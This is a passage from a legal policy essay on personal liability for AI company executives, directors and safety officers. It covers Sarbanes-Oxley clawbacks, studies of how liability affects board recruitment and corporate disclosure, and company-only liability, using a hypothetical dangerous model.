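Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 instead requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to return pay if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. They must return any bonus, incentive pay and share awards they received in the 12 months after the company first published the false figures, and any profits from selling its shares in that time. In 2016 a federal appeals court confirmed in *SEC v. Jensen* that the misconduct need not be their own. Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto,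 agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million although the SEC had not accused him of any wrongdoing.

The argument for section 304 is that the executive was paid for results that the company had not achieved. He returns a windfall and is not treated as a criminal. Section 304 does not cover salary, so a copy of it would take nothing from the safety officer in the example. The Californian initiative would take her whole salary, even though it is payment for work and not a reward for false results.

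Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not say that the executive must have been in office when the company published the false accounts. If a court read it literally, a chief executive who arrived six months later could have to return a signing bonus. An AI law could avoid this by recovering only rewards linked to the model in question, such as a bonus for launching it or for the revenue it earned. An executive hired after the launch would have no launch bonus to return, but she could have to return a bonus for later increasing the model's number of users.

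Companies can also write such rules into their own contracts. Under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors should consider whether a company can recover pay from executives whose acts or omissions contributed to a crime, and whether it has tried to. Recovery depends on the executive's own part in the crime, so a newcomer would lose pay only for her own failings.

### What liability does to recruitment and conduct

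The clearest evidence on recruitment comes from India. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021), in *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?*, found that introducing personal liability for corporate wrongdoing there deterred people from serving on boards. Directors with expertise were more likely to leave, and their departures lowered the value of the companies by an estimated 1.16 per cent, or $116 million for a company worth $10 billion.

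The deterrent effect was stronger at companies that faced more litigation and regulation, were harder to monitor, or gave directors weak financial incentives. AI developers clearly match the first two descriptions, but few of them pay badly, which may offset some of the effect. The finding that experts left is more worrying for AI safety than the overall figure, because few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

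The study covers independent directors, who work part-time and can easily give up a seat. A full-time safety officer may be less willing to leave, and might have taken the job because she is worried about AI. A fall in a company's value also does not show that its products became more dangerous. The remaining directors may have been more careful, which would benefit customers without necessarily raising the share price.

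Other researchers have studied what companies do when the threat of a lawsuit falls. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states passed laws requiring shareholders to ask the board to act before bringing any derivative suit, even where asking would be futile. These laws made such suits much harder to bring. Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare companies incorporated in those states with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after each change.

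Ian Appel found in *Governance by Litigation* (2019) that companies covered by the laws adopted more provisions that protect managers from shareholders, which suggests that the threat of a suit had restrained them. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018) that the companies also voluntarily published more information, such as earnings forecasts. Their managers had apparently disclosed less before partly because they feared being sued over what they said. The threat of liability could likewise discourage AI developers from disclosing what their tests find, and regulators and the public depend on those disclosures.

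These studies measure governance and disclosure, not injuries, and derivative suits are only one source of personal liability. They do not show whether the safety officer in the example would have switched the model off sooner if she had faced a $1 million penalty. She probably would have, since she had little to lose by doing so and the decision was entirely within her power. It is much harder to guess whether the penalty would have affected her decision to take the job.

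Supporters of personal liability argue mostly from leaders' incentives. Tsetis objects that AI leaders can make billions from decisions for which they risk nothing personally. The Common Dreams article compares them to drunk drivers, who choose to put other people at risk. Both arguments are strongest against a founder with a large stake who decided to release the model. They are weaker against a salaried newcomer who had no part in that decision, though she too becomes responsible if she sees the danger and keeps the model available.

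### Holding only the company responsible

Holding only the company liable, as Slabe's proposed crime would, avoids disputes over appointment dates. Petrin expects AI to push the law in this direction. As AI systems make more decisions, it will be harder to find a person whose mistake caused a harm, and a company's liability should not depend on finding one. He thinks courts should ask whether the business as a whole fell below a reasonable standard. Managers would mainly be responsible for maintaining good systems and controls, and their personal liability would become marginal.

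Some American courts already combine the knowledge of several employees and treat it as the company's own. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a related idea in Australian law, which lets courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices without finding any individual at fault. The paper suggests that a technology company with a poor safety culture and no proper process for testing its products could count as reckless, but notes that applying this to AI agents would require changes to civil and criminal law.

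This approach works well for the 5 June injury because the company had held the report since May, even though the safety officer had not read it. The company could also be liable for the April injury if it had tested the model carelessly before release. Both victims could therefore still be compensated if the officer is excused, as long as the company can pay.

The approach works less well if the company is bankrupt, or if an individual hides the danger from everyone else. If the safety officer had deleted the May report, expecting to leave before anyone found out, a possible fine on the company would have done little to deter her. Petrin's proposal is easiest to accept for honest mistakes in complicated systems, where it is often unclear what any one person should have done differently. Lying about a known danger is a simple act by an identifiable person, and AI does not make it harder to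 tell who lied.

A safety officer would also lose the leverage that personal liability can give her over colleagues, though a large enough penalty on the company might lead them to withdraw a dangerous model anyway.

### Directors and safety officers

By contrast, a part-time director who joined the same board on 1 June could not switch the model off herself and might not attend a meeting until September. She would be unlikely to see the May report unless someone sent it to her. It would be reasonable to give her until her first full meeting to learn about the models the company already sells, provided she asks about their safety before then.

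Ignorance should not protect her for much longer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Canadian government guidance that directors must stay informed about their company's activities and cannot avoid liability by claiming not to know about them. If the safety officer sent her the report on 15 June, the September meeting would be too late to respond. She could ask for an emergency call that week, and put her objection in writing if the other directors refused to act.

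Directors also have power that safety officers lack. As a board, they can replace the chief executive, pay for more testing and give the safety officer authority to withdraw a model. That is a good reason to judge them on how they organised the company's safety work, including whether they ever gave her that authority. Recovering launch bonuses would make sense for executives who also sit on the board, but would achieve little with independent directors, who should not be receiving such bonuses.

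State legislators have limited control over these duties. Many companies based in California are incorporated in Delaware, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that Delaware law generally governs what their directors owe to the company. California can fine a director for breaking its safety rules, as the initiative would have done, but it could not easily change the duty of oversight for directors of those companies.

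A safety officer usually learns of a danger first and has the expertise to understand it, so she needs less time than a director to respond to a report. But her liability should depend on what she had the power to do. If she can switch the model off, a memo to the board should not be enough to protect her. Otherwise, she should not be liable once she has clearly advised the people who can withdraw the model to do so and has made any report to the regulator that the law requires.

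Holding a safety officer liable merely because of her position would be the worst option. She would be liable for other people's decisions, often without a founder's wealth or a director's vote. Experienced candidates would probably refuse the job unless the company gave them a veto over releases. Some companies might agree, which would make their models safer. Others could give the title to someone junior who did not understand the risk and could be punished for harm they were unable to prevent.
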